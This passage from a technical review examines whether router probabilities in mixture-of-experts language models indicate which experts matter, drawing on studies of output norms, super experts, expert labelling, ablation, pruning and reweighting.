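| B | 0.2 | 8 | (0, 1.6) | 1.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 3 | (−0.6, 0) | 0.6 | −0.6 |

A has three times B's gate weight, yet B's contribution is almost three times as long as A's. The ratio of two gate weights depends only on the difference between the router scores, so

$$\frac{\lVert c_A \rVert}{\lVert c_B \rVert} = e^{s_A - s_B} \, \frac{\lVert E_A(x) \rVert}{\lVert E_B(x) \rVert}$$

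A's score lead of ln 3 would make its contribution larger if B's output were less than three times as long as A's, but B's output is eight times as long, so B contributes more. If the lead were only 0.1, B would contribute more with an output just 11% longer than A's. Ranking experts' contributions by router probability is therefore safest when the gaps between scores are wide and the outputs have similar lengths.

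Length doesn't show what a contribution does to the prediction, either. To predict the next token, the model scales the final residual stream to a standard size and takes its dot product with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result is the token's logit, and a higher logit makes the token more probable. Direct logit attribution treats the scaling as fixed, which makes the logit a sum with one term for each component:

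$$a_{i,t} \approx \frac{1}{\rho} \, c_i \cdot u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the vector for token $t$ and $\rho$ is the size of the final residual stream. The last column of the table uses $u_t = (1, 0)$ and $\rho = 1$. B makes the longest contribution but has no direct effect on this token, and C cancels A exactly. For a token in direction (0, 1), B would have an effect of 1.6 and the other two would have none.

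This estimate covers only the direct path to the logit. It leaves out whatever later layers compute from the contribution, and any effect that attention carries to other tokens.

### Scores and the expert's internal response

Training gives some reason to expect premise 3 to hold. A router row is roughly a weighted sum of the hidden states on which its expert ran, and Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, point out that much the same is true inside the expert. Most current experts compute

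$$E_i(x) = W_i^{\text{down}} \left( \text{SiLU}(W_i^{\text{gate}} x) \odot W_i^{\text{up}} x \right)$$

The expert multiplies the hidden state $x$ by two matrices to get two sets of preactivations. One set passes through SiLU, a function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The expert then multiplies the two sets entry by entry, and a third matrix turns the products into the output. The gradient on any row of the first two matrices is some number times $x$, as it is for the router row, so the router row and the expert's rows accumulate the same hidden states with different weights. A new token whose hidden state resembles those should get both a high router score and large preactivations.

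Ahrac and colleagues found that higher router scores went with longer preactivation vectors in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, measured on the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. They also removed the component of the experts' inputs along the router row, one layer at a time, without changing the selection or the gate weights. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, the loss rose between 1.6 and 54 times as much as it typically did when they removed one of 32 comparison directions. So the direction the router uses to select an expert also matters for what the expert computes.

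However, a long preactivation vector doesn't guarantee a long output. If the gate preactivations are (−10, −10), the vector has length about 14, but SiLU shrinks both entries to less than 0.001 in magnitude, and the output is close to zero.

Ahrac and colleagues also standardised the scores and lengths separately for each expert, so their result means that an expert produces a longer output vector on tokens where its score is unusually high for that expert. This supports comparing one expert across different texts, but it doesn't show that the highest-scoring expert at a given token produces the longest vector.

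They argue that a balancing loss breaks this link, because it adds every token's hidden state to every router row. In two models with the same architecture, the average cosine similarity between router rows was about 0.6 with a balancing loss, and between 0.13 and 0.32 with a bias instead. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.) This similarity may matter less than it seems, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. The rows (5, 1) and (5, −1) have a similarity of 0.92, and the rows (0, 1) and (0, −1) have a similarity of −1, but both pairs produce the same difference in scores for any hidden state. OLMoE was trained with a balancing loss, and its scores still track its experts' responses.

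### Output lengths in three models

Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, measured the length of every expert's output vector. They saved the hidden states from an ordinary run and fed each one to all the experts in its layer, including those the router had not selected.

In Mixtral, the two selected experts usually had the output vectors with the largest norms. On a passage of about 1,100 tokens, the expert with the largest norm most often had the highest router score, the expert with the second-largest most often had the second-highest, and so on through all eight.

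DeepSeekMoE showed this pattern only among the experts with the longest outputs. The top five of its 64 experts by output length most often received the highest scores, but the experts with the shortest outputs also received high scores more often than low ones. In Grok-1, experts with longer outputs tended to receive lower scores. Lo and colleagues suspect that Grok's activation function is responsible, since only about a quarter of the neurons in a Grok expert were noticeably active, compared with more than 99% in the other two models.

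According to the paper's abstract, routers usually select experts with larger output norms. The measurements support this for Mixtral, partly for DeepSeekMoE and not for Grok-1. In Mixtral, experts with higher gate weights also tend to have larger output norms, so the gate weights understate how unequal the contributions are. If two experts have gate weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and output norms of 12 and 10, their contributions have norms of 8.4 and 3. In DeepSeekMoE, an expert with a high score could have a very large or very small output norm, and the router's scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

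These counts of rankings cover all the experts in a layer, most of which don't run. Premise 3 depends on how much the lengths differ among the selected experts, which a ranking doesn't measure. Lengths are also hard to compare across layers, because in Mixtral they grow with depth.

The directions of the experts' outputs matter too. In DeepSeekMoE, different experts' outputs were close to perpendicular in every layer but the last. In Grok-1, they pointed in similar directions on a short test sentence. If two selected experts produce nearly the same vector, gate weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give almost the same combined output as 0.5 and 0.5, so a high gate weight doesn't show that an expert adds something the other doesn't.

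### Whether the top expert can stand in for the rest

In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) argue that the expert with the highest gate weight contributes most of the layer's output in DeepSeekMoE, so a layer could run that expert alone and produce nearly the same result. The model runs six routed experts per token plus two shared ones. They added either the top-weighted expert's contribution or all six routed experts' contributions to the residual stream from just before the experts' step. The two resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.95.

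Chaudhari and colleagues also decoded both vectors with the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to a vector from an earlier layer to see which tokens it makes most likely. The predictions were nearly identical. The researchers conclude that the other five experts contribute very little.

But both vectors contain the same residual stream, which may be much longer than anything the experts add to it. If the residual stream in the toy layer is (5, 0) before the experts run, adding only A's contribution gives (5.6, 0), and adding all three contributions gives (5, 1.6). These two results have a cosine similarity of 0.95, even though A's contribution is perpendicular to the layer's output. Adding no expert leaves (5, 0), which also has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the full result.

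A stricter test would compare the contributions without the residual stream. Measurements by Lo and colleagues suggest that the six contributions are nearly perpendicular. If they were exactly perpendicular and the largest were twice as long as each of the others, its cosine similarity with the sum of all six would be $2/\sqrt{4 + 5}$, or 0.67. If all six were the same length, each one's similarity with the sum would be 0.41.

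The more convincing result in *MoE Lens* is that perplexity rose by only about 5% when the model used one routed expert instead of six. The shared residual stream can't inflate this figure. The result suggests that the other five experts were of little use on those texts, but it isn't evidence that the gate weight indicates which expert is useful. Running only the lowest-weighted of the six would test that, and running none of them would show how well the model performs without any routed experts.

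### Super experts

A few experts have extremely high router scores and large outputs, for reasons unrelated to the text's subject. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, recorded the largest output value of every expert in several models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three of the 6,144 experts reached 744, 540 and 430. The next highest reached 63.5, and 99.5% stayed below about 7. Mixtral has one such "super expert" among 256, and DeepSeek-R1 has ten among more than 15,000.

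The extreme outputs arise at attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a sink as a token that attracts a disproportionate share of attention although it carries little information. It is often the first token of the text. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router gives the super experts exceptionally high scores on the first token but spreads its scores more evenly over the experts on other tokens. The super experts then write a few enormous values into the residual stream, which make the token a sink in later attention layers.

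Premise 3 holds about as well as it could on a first token, because the score and the output are both extreme. But Su and colleagues found the same super experts on web text, an encyclopedia, Chinese exam questions, school mathematics and code. If one of these experts gets a very high probability at the start of a court judgment, that reflects the token's position and isn't evidence that the expert specializes in law.

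Such outputs can also distort averages. If an expert makes contributions of length 1 on 100 ordinary tokens and one of length 500 on a first token, the average length is about 6. A method that uses only the largest contributions would include only the first token.

Direct logit attribution has the opposite problem because it misses the super expert's indirect effect on later predictions. The super expert writes its huge vector at the first token, which can affect later predictions only through attention, so its direct effect on them is zero. Yet deleting the three super experts makes Qwen3-30B-A3B produce repetitive, useless text. The size of an expert's output isn't a reliable sign of importance either, because some experts in the final layers also write extreme values, but Su and colleagues judge these to matter much less.

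### Labels from the largest contributions

Besides the gate weight, Herbst and colleagues reject the summed activations of an expert's neurons as a sign of how active it is, since the last matrix still has to turn those activations into an output. Instead, they rank sequences of text by the expert's largest contribution at any one token:

$$\text{score}_i(q) = \max_{x \in q} \; g_i(x) \, \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$$

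where $q$ is a sequence. They took one random 32-token sequence from each document in a version of the Pile until they had two million tokens, and kept the 40 highest-scoring sequences for each expert. A language model received 20 of these, along with the three tokens that the expert's output promoted most at its peaks, and wrote a one-sentence label. The same model, in a separate step, then judged whether the label fitted 20 other sequences. Ten came from the expert's own top 40 and ten came from other experts in the layer.

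They did this for every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B many exceeded 0.9.

One labelled expert, expert 3 in layer 4 of OLMoE, comes close to being a legal expert. Its largest contributions occur mostly in patents and legal documents, and its output promotes words such as "patents", "applications" and "inventor". Many other experts have narrower labels. One in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and one in a late layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Herbst and colleagues call experts "task experts" and conclude that they are neither broad subject specialists nor simple processors of particular tokens.

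The failures show how a subject label can arise by accident. For one expert in layer 24 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the language model wrote a label about philosophical, legal or logical propositions, apparently because the examples mentioned Murphy's Law and Socrates, and the label scored only 0.30. The expert also made large contributions in everyday and technical passages, and Herbst and colleagues concluded on inspection that it responds to explanations and causal reasoning on any topic. For an expert in layer 11 of OLMoE, 11 of the 20 examples contained "i.e.", so the label was about abbreviations. This label missed cases such as "j" followed by "ungle", and matched only three of the ten test passages on which the expert was active.

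### The trigger-and-target test

A label can describe the texts on which an expert is active without showing that the expert helps to predict the next word. To test whether it does, Herbst and colleagues had a language model write new sentences from the label alone. Each sentence has a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, which the expert's output should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They chose ten experts at random from each of three OLMoE layers, used 20 sentences per expert, and ranked all the experts in the layer by their direct logit attribution to the target.

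In most cases the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. Ranking in the top eight is weak evidence, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token and the rest have an attribution of zero, so any expert that runs and raises the target's logit at all must be in the top eight. An expert is much less likely to rank first by chance.

The labelled expert ran consistently on the matched sentences and often had the largest attribution. On sentences written for other experts, it did not run in 80% of cases. That figure is informative mainly in comparison with the matched sentences, since an average OLMoE expert doesn't run on 87.5% of tokens.

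Herbst and colleagues call this causal attribution, but the test doesn't remove any experts. In the toy layer, A has the highest attribution of the three experts for a token in direction (1, 0), yet C cancels A's output and the layer as a whole does nothing for that token. Later layers could also cancel A's effect, or produce it without A. One of the three layers tested, layer 4, has eleven more layers after it in OLMoE. Herbst and colleagues warn that projecting early-layer vectors onto the vocabulary gives noisy results, and they recommend checking labels with ablations.

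The choice of sentences also limits what the test can establish. If an expert handles patents and nine unrelated kinds of text, sentences written from the label "patents" will test only how it handles patents. The test can confirm that the label describes something the expert does, but not show what else the expert does.

### Specialised inputs and specialised outputs

Herbst and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into clusters of related tokens, based on the vectors the model uses to compute its logits. They measured routing specialisation by comparing the clusters of the tokens an expert receives with the average for its layer, and functional specialisation by making the same comparison for the tokens that the expert's output promotes.

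The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $P$ is the expert's distribution over the clusters, $Q$ is the layer's average and $M$ is halfway between them, then

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_c P_c \log_2 \frac{P_c}{M_c} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_c Q_c \log_2 \frac{Q_c}{M_c}$$

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no clusters in common.

In OLMoE, routing specialisation rose in the early layers and more strongly in the middle layers, while functional specialisation rose sharply in the late layers. A correct description of the tokens that a late expert receives could therefore miss what is most distinctive about it. For example, an expert might receive words from every subject but promote a narrow set of continuations, such as closing brackets.

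They repeated the measurement with different numbers of clusters, from 10 to 5,000. In the late layers, functional specialisation was much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as strong support for the view that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. Part of the difference is built into the measure. An expert that promotes words from only one of two equally common clusters scores 0.31, while one that promotes words from only one of ten scores 0.76. Dividing a cluster into smaller ones can't lower the divergence, so finer clusters will tend to give almost any expert a higher score. This doesn't affect the rise from early to late layers at a fixed number of clusters, though the early values are less reliable because of the noisy projections.

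### Peak examples and ordinary tokens

Coherent labels seem to conflict with the evidence from Lasy and colleagues that the features selecting an expert cover many unrelated subjects. Both groups studied OLMoE, so the model doesn't explain the difference. But they used different samples and scoring methods to test their descriptions.

At OLMoE's average load, an expert would run on about 250,000 of the two million tokens. The label and its test both use only 40 sequences, which may contain as few as 40 peak tokens, or 0.016% of the expert's tokens. Suppose legal text makes up 5% of the expert's tokens and produces contributions three times as long as the rest. All 40 sequences could then be legal text. The label "legal text" would get a perfect score on the held-out peaks but would not describe 95% of the expert's tokens.

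This may help explain why contribution-based labels averaged only 0.31 on OLMoE when Lasy and colleagues tested them on ordinary routed tokens. The labels for 19% of the experts were so narrow that they scored zero.

However, much of the drop from 0.8 comes from the scoring. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so answering "yes" every time would give an F1 of 0.67. In the test by Lasy and colleagues, only 15 of the 100 passages were positive, so it would give 0.26. A label that matches 80% of the positives and wrongly matches 20% of the negatives would score 0.80 in the first test and 0.55 in the second. Lasy and colleagues also used a stricter scorer, which required the context to match the description, whereas the scorer in the first test accepted a rough fit.

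The imbalance alone would therefore lower a typical label from 0.80 to about 0.55, and the change of sample and the stricter scorer probably account for most of the remaining drop. Their separate effects are unknown. One could measure them by changing the sample, the balance and the scorer one at a time for a fixed set of labels.

The two tests also measure different things. Lasy and colleagues test whether a description predicts when an expert runs. A description that perfectly predicts when the expert contributes a lot could fail this test, because the expert may also run on many tokens to which it adds almost nothing. If so, the peak-based label would be a fair description of what the expert adds to the output, and the tokens on unrelated subjects would mostly be ones on which it has little effect.

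To find out, a researcher could take a random sample of all the tokens on which an expert runs and calculate how much of its total contribution falls on tokens that fit the label:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\sum_{x \in \text{label}} g_i(x) \, \lVert E_i(x) \rVert}{\sum_{x \in X_i} g_i(x) \, \lVert E_i(x) \rVert}$$

where $X_i$ is the sample and the upper sum covers only the tokens that fit the label. If 5% of the tokens are legal with contributions of length 3, and the other 95% have contributions of length 1, the legal share is about 14%. The label would then leave out most of what the expert writes. If the contributions on the other tokens have a length of only 0.05, the legal share is 76%, and calling it a legal expert would be reasonable even though most of its tokens aren't legal. Attention sinks would need separate treatment, since one of them could outweigh everything else in the sum.

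A low share wouldn't necessarily mean that an expert does several unrelated jobs. It might apply one operation to many subjects, as the expert on explanations in Qwen3-30B-A3B seems to. The expert's neurons could help to distinguish these cases, because its contribution is a sum over them:

$$g_i(x) \, E_i(x) = \sum_j g_i(x) \, h_{ij}(x) \, v_{ij}$$

where $h_{ij}(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $v_{ij}$ is the vector that this neuron writes. Zhou and colleagues score each neuron in a domain by combining these three factors over all the tokens that the expert processes there:

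$$I_{ij} = \lVert v_{ij} \rVert \sqrt{\sum_x g_i(x)^2 \, h_{ij}(x)^2}$$

As a control, they recalculate the score with every gate weight set to 1, so it depends on when the expert runs but not on how heavily the layer weights its output. If legal text and cooking recipes activate the same neurons in an expert, the expert may be applying one operation to both. If they activate different neurons, the expert is more like several small networks that share a router row.

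Herbst and colleagues report that single neurons in mixture-of-experts models identify concepts such as parts of speech or elements of code better than single neurons in ordinary models do. They see this as a reason to treat a whole expert as one interpretable unit. But each of the 1,024 neurons in an OLMoE expert could have a clear meaning without those meanings having anything in common. The comparison also somewhat favours the mixture-of-experts models, because it uses the best result for each concept from any expert in any layer. OLMoE has 1,024 experts to choose from, while the ordinary model OLMo-7B has only 32 layers.

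## What happens when an expert is removed, reweighted or replaced

An expert may be unnecessary even if its contribution is large, so premise 4, that the model's output depends on the contribution, needs a separate test. Testing it means changing something inside the model and measuring the prediction again.

### Several ways to remove an expert

"Removing expert A" can mean several different operations. The toy layer normally outputs (0, 1.6). If A's output becomes zero and B and C keep their gate weights of 0.2 each, the layer outputs (−0.6, 1.6). If the layer also rescales the remaining gate weights to sum to 1, B and C get 0.5 each and the output is (−1.5, 4).

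Zeroing moves the layer's output by exactly the length of A's contribution, 0.6. With rescaling, the movement is

$$y^{(-i)} - y = \frac{g_i}{1 - g_i} \left( y - E_i(x) \right)$$

which for A is 1.5 × (−1, 1.6). This depends on how A's output differs from the whole mixture, as the training gradient does. Suppose the loss falls as the second coordinate rises. Zeroing A then has no effect, because A writes nothing there, while removing A with rescaling lowers the loss. A researcher would call A irrelevant after one experiment and harmful after the other.

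A third option is to replace A. *MoNE*, a pruning method, replaces the removed expert with its average output, which tests whether the model depends on A's response to this particular token or only on a constant. In a pruned model, the router also fills A's place with the next-ranked expert, here D. The table assumes that A's average output is (0.5, 0.5) and that D would output (4, 0).

| What the layer does | Layer output | Distance from the original |
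|---|---|---|
| Zeroes A, keeps the other gate weights | (−0.6, 1.6) | 0.6 |
| Zeroes A, rescales the other gate weights | (−1.5, 4) | 2.8 |
| Uses A's average output | (−0.3, 1.9) | 0.4 |
| Runs D instead of A, rescales | (−0.65, 3.38) | 1.9 |

Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *What We Keep of What We Forget*, tested this choice by fixing the list of removed experts and varying only what the layer did without them. In OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which do not rescale their gate weights during training, rescaling after pruning lowered average accuracy on nine tests by 0.8 to 8.5 points. Moonlight and Granite, which do rescale during training, scored 1.7 and 2.1 points higher with rescaling than without it when half of their experts were removed.

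The damage in OLMoE comes from the experts that remain. If the removed experts held a total probability of $P$, rescaling multiplies every other gate weight by $1/(1-P)$. In an unrescaled toy layer, deleting A (0.56) raises B's gate weight from 0.19 to 0.42. Some of the resulting damage would occur because B is weighted too heavily, and that part would not be evidence about A. *GEAR²* (2026), another pruning method, avoids this by keeping the original weights and scaling the substitute expert by the removed expert's weight.

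Once a model has lost many experts, the router sends nearly every token to at least one substitute. *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (2026) separates tokens that keep all their original experts, tokens that lose some and tokens that lose all. If half of the 64 experts in an OLMoE layer were deleted at random, a token would keep all eight of its chosen experts only about 0.2% of the time. A pruned model's score therefore reflects the substitutes as well as the missing experts. A single expert's effect is easier to interpret if researchers zero that expert at one token and leave the other gate weights unchanged.

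### Ranking the experts that run on one token

Engmann and colleagues used that method to test whether routing statistics reveal which experts matter. They studied OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and calculated four statistics for every expert over a body of encyclopedia text:

- how often the expert runs
- the average length of its output
- its mean gate weight on the tokens where it runs
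- the standard deviation of its activations

They then took 200 token positions for each statistic in each of five layers per model. At each position, they ranked only the routed experts that ran. They zeroed the highest-ranked one and recorded the rise in loss, then did the same for the lowest. If the statistic is a good guide to importance, zeroing the highest-ranked expert should usually raise the loss more.

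The reported effect size is Cohen's d, the average difference between the two rises divided by the standard deviation of those differences. If the differences were normally distributed, a d of 0.23 would mean that the higher-ranked expert mattered more on about 59% of tokens, compared with 50% by chance.

The 60 tests covered four statistics at five layers in each of three models, and none passed. To pass, a result needed a p-value below 0.0025 (corrected for the 20 tests per model) and support from a second test, the Wilcoxon test, which is less sensitive to extreme values.

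Engmann and colleagues also ranked the experts by their gate weight at the token being tested. This ranking predicted importance at one of 15 layers, the last layer of OLMoE, where d was 0.231 (p = 0.0013). They take this as proof that 200 tokens were enough to find an effect, and conclude that the population statistics do not predict importance.

That conclusion is a little too strong. With 200 tokens, an effect has to reach about 0.22 to get a p-value below 0.0025, so weaker effects had almost no chance of passing. The one success, in OLMoE, had an easier threshold of 0.01, and Engmann and colleagues applied the second test, the Wilcoxon, inconsistently. In the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, the standard deviation of activations had a d of 0.222 and a p-value of 0.002, but they reject this result as noise because the Wilcoxon test gave 0.036. They accept the OLMoE result even though its Wilcoxon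 p-value of 0.019 is also above the corrected threshold. A consistent rule would accept both results or reject both.

The published effect sizes contain more information than the count of passes. Averaging them over the 15 layers gives this picture:

| Statistic used to rank the experts | Layers with a positive effect | Average d | Largest d |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the expert runs | 10 of 15 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
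| Average length of output | 14 of 15 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Mean gate weight when running | 8 of 15 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Standard deviation of activations | 12 of 15 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Gate weight at this token | 13 of 15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Engmann and colleagues write that the signs are inconsistent within each statistic, as they would be if there were no effect. This description fits the mean gate weight but hardly fits the output length, which has the expected sign in 14 layers. The tests may not be independent, so the sign count is only suggestive. Output length and the gate weight at the token itself probably predict importance, but very weakly. An average d of 0.08 would correspond to about 53% of tokens.

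Of the four statistics, the mean gate weight is the most similar to the evidence used to give an expert a label such as "legal expert", and it did no better than chance.

In Qwen1.5-MoE, zeroing an expert with a higher gate weight tended to change the layer's output more, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.74 across the 60 routed experts. Part of this correlation is automatic, because each expert's output is multiplied by its gate weight. The size of the change correlated much less with the expert's effect on the logits, at 0.08 in the first layer and between 0.28 and 0.39 in the four later layers tested. In OLMoE, the correlation between output change and effect on the logits strengthened only in the last layer. The results from these models therefore support premise 3 more strongly than premise 4.

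The experiment covers only one kind of text and models that run 7% to 12.5% of their routed experts, so the result might differ in Mixtral, which runs two of eight. It also measures the loss only on the next token, so a super expert, which affects later tokens through attention, could look harmless. The test compares different experts at the same token, so it can't show whether a particular expert matters more on legal text than on recipes.

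### Removing seven of eight

The effects may be weak because a layer can do without nearly any of its experts, in which case no ranking could separate the important ones from the rest. Engmann and colleagues tested this in OLMoE by zeroing more and more of each token's eight active experts, starting with the one with the highest gate weight. They used 500 tokens per layer and measured the rise in loss in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm.

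| OLMoE layer | Average rise, one expert removed | Average rise, seven removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.068 |
| 7 | 0.009 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 15 (last) | 0.082 | 0.431 |

In the tested layers up to layer 9, removing seven of eight experts increases the loss by at most 0.083 nats on average, equivalent to a rise of about 9% in perplexity. In the last layer, the same removal raises perplexity by about 54%.

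This helps answer whether a model that predicts well with only its top-weighted expert would do as well with only its lowest-weighted one, which *MoE Lens* left open. In OLMoE, the expert left after seven removals is always the one with the lowest gate weight. Since OLMoE doesn't rescale the gate weights, that expert's contribution stays small and the layer adds very little. The model's predictions barely get worse, which suggests that they don't depend on keeping the top expert, at least in a single early or middle layer.

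Removing experts raises the loss sharply on a small share of tokens, which an average can obscure. With seven experts removed, the median rise in loss was below 0.02 nats in every layer. But on the worst 5% of tokens, the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats in the last layer, so the probability of the correct token fell to a fourteenth or less of its original value. In the other layers, that threshold was at most 0.71 nats, which corresponds to a fall to about half the original probability.

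Each removal also affected only one layer at one token. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), by Ternovtsii and Bilak, instead zeroed the experts throughout two small models, and perplexity rose from 33.9 to 494.5 in one and from 34.6 to 846.9 in the other. So a model can depend heavily on its experts as a group even when removing almost any one of them does little harm.

### Why pruning by routing statistics still works

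Pruning methods delete large numbers of experts based on routing statistics, often with good results. Engmann and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. If most removals in most layers do little harm, almost any selection rule will look good, whether or not it identifies the important experts.

A rule for choosing which experts to delete can be useful even if it contains little information about most of them. Suppose only two of a layer's 64 experts are indispensable. Deleting 16 at random spares both about 56% of the time. If a rule ranks these two near the top, deleting the 16 lowest-ranked experts always spares them, even if the rule orders the other 62 at random.

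Removing the super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B ruins its output, but when Su and colleagues removed random experts instead, the model still reasoned through mathematics problems. Ali and colleagues traced the poor results of frequency-based pruning on DeepSeek-V2-Lite to a single super expert. Pruning experts by how often they run can evidently remove the ones that matter most.

In an attempt to improve pruning, Lasby and colleagues score each expert by its gate value times the length of its output, averaged over only the tokens on which the expert runs. A rarely used specialist can therefore score highly. For example, an expert that runs on 1% of tokens with contributions of length 3 scores 3, while one that runs on half the tokens with contributions of length 0.2 scores 0.2. If the average covered all tokens, they would score 0.03 and 0.1, and the pruner would delete the specialist.

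It isn't clear that the gate value improves the criterion. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) lists two similar criteria that omit it. One adds up the lengths of an expert's outputs, and the other averages them. According to Ali and colleagues, *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (2026) recommends the average because it is the most stable across different kinds of text. If output length alone is the better guide, the router's part of the score contributes little.

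Redundancy can't be the whole explanation, though, because how well pruning appears to work depends on the test. When Ali and colleagues replaced a quarter of the experts with their average outputs, the models kept 92% to 97% of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They kept only 5% to 65% of their score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require a written solution, and at most 17% on writing code.

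The text used to choose the experts mattered as well. When the experts were chosen on text from the same domain, OLMoE kept 97% of its GSM8K score after losing half of them. Statistics about experts therefore contain information about which ones a task needs, at least when a pruner uses them to choose a large group. This doesn't contradict the results of Engmann and colleagues, since a tendency too weak to detect at a single token can add up over thousands of tokens and hundreds of experts.

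Zhou and colleagues found a much stronger effect when they removed individual neurons within experts rather than whole experts. Removing the 10% of routed neurons they had ranked as most important for a domain reduced test scores on code and mathematics almost to zero. Removing the same number at random lowered scores by at most 15.9 points. The targeted removal did more damage in 94 of 96 comparisons.

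A domain may therefore depend on neurons scattered across many experts. In that case, "the legal expert" could be the wrong unit to look for, even in a model with parts devoted to law.

### Replacing the whole set

Zeroing an expert shows whether the layer can do without it, but not whether a different set of experts would have worked equally well. Yoon and colleagues studied the second question using a model's own correct solutions to difficult mathematics problems. At one token in one layer, they replaced the router's chosen experts with another set of the same size, let the rest of the model run as usual, and recorded the probability of the solution's next token.

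For each token, they tried 32 alternative sets of experts. To get each set, they added random noise to the scores of the layer's 32 highest-scoring experts and took the new top k. They then grouped tokens by the average probability that the model gave to the next token when using these sets. Tokens above 90% are "confident", those between 50% and 90% are "ambiguous", and the rest are "fragile". The results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B are as follows.

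| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's set is the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability of the next token with the router's set | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best set | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

The choice of experts hardly matters on confident tokens, because the router's set already gives the next token a probability of 99.6% and the best alternative can add only 0.2 points. The best set adds 20.4 points on fragile tokens, but the router almost never picks it.

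Yoon and colleagues conclude that the router is "uninformative" on fragile tokens, but being the best of 33 sets is a demanding standard that a randomly chosen set would meet only 3% of the time. The size of the gap isn't surprising either. If 33 equally good sets scattered around the same average with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best would land about 20 points above that average by chance.

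The rankings below first place are a fairer measure. On fragile tokens, the router's set was among the best ten 36.7% of the time, somewhat more than the 30.3% expected by chance, but among the best five only 10.5% of the time, compared with 15.2% by chance. This is probably because the router's set contains the highest-scoring experts, while the noisy alternatives are more varied and so produce more of the very good and very bad results. The router's choice on these tokens is probably close to average, which is a weaker criticism than the 0.8% figure alone would support.

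The results also differ between models and layers. In the first and middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router's set reached the top ten on about 40% of fragile tokens. In OLMoE's last layer, it did so on 59% of them, nearly twice the rate expected by chance. This is also the layer where Engmann and colleagues found that the gate weight at a token best predicts an expert's importance, although the two groups used different versions of the model. OLMoE's last router may be better than the others at identifying which experts matter.

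Yoon and colleagues also retrained the last router, which holds less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, to prefer the better sets. Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b then solved more competition problems when allowed several attempts, though Yoon and colleagues describe the gains as small. This suggests that some errors on hard tokens come from the routing rather than a lack of capable experts. On the original solutions, the retrained router found the best set for fragile tokens 1.9% of the time, up from 0.6%, but the average probability with its chosen set fell from 37.5% to 35.0%.

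Another reason to treat the 20-point gap as an upper estimate is that some tokens in the correct solutions may have been sampled by luck. A set of experts that gives such a token a low probability might still be good, because another token could also have led to a correct answer.

Premise 4 has problems whether or not the choice of experts matters. When the model is confident, the chosen experts may all have high router probabilities, but many other sets would lead to the same token. High probabilities are also weak evidence that the router chose the right experts in cases where the choice matters.

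### Turning experts up and down

Reweighting an expert is a smaller change than removing it, and has produced some of the best evidence that particular experts matter. Hu and colleagues looked for "domain experts", which a model uses often and confidently in one domain, and "driver experts", whose router scores have a large effect on the output distribution. They multiplied these experts' router scores by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8 and tested three models.

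Turning driver experts down clearly hurt accuracy on two of the three tasks. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 75.2% in Mixtral, from 84.6% to 75.8% in DeepSeek-MoE and from 81.2% to 75.0% in Qwen-MoE. It fell by 8 to 11 points on recognising emotions in dialogue, but by a point or less on MMLU. Turning the experts up raised accuracy everywhere, but the gains on GSM8K were no more than about two points, which could plausibly be due to chance.

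These are real effects on the model's answers, which routing charts can't show. It is less certain how much they reveal about the chosen experts, because the tables include no comparison with randomly chosen experts, and a similar change to any busy expert might do similar damage. The result is also partly circular, since driver experts are defined as those whose scores strongly affect the output. In all three models, raising domain experts gave the same GSM8K accuracy as raising driver experts, to four decimal places. Either the two groups consisted of the same experts or someone copied the numbers by mistake.

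Multiplying a raw score is also an unreliable way to increase an expert's weight, because it lowers the weight when the score is negative. In the toy layer, multiplying A's score of 1.10 by 1.2 gives 1.32 and raises its gate weight from 0.60 to 0.65. If every score were 5 lower, the original router probabilities would be unchanged, but multiplying A's score of −3.90 by 1.2 would give −4.68 and lower its gate weight to 0.41. This may not have happened often, since the accuracy changes all went in the expected direction, but adding a constant to the score would avoid the problem.

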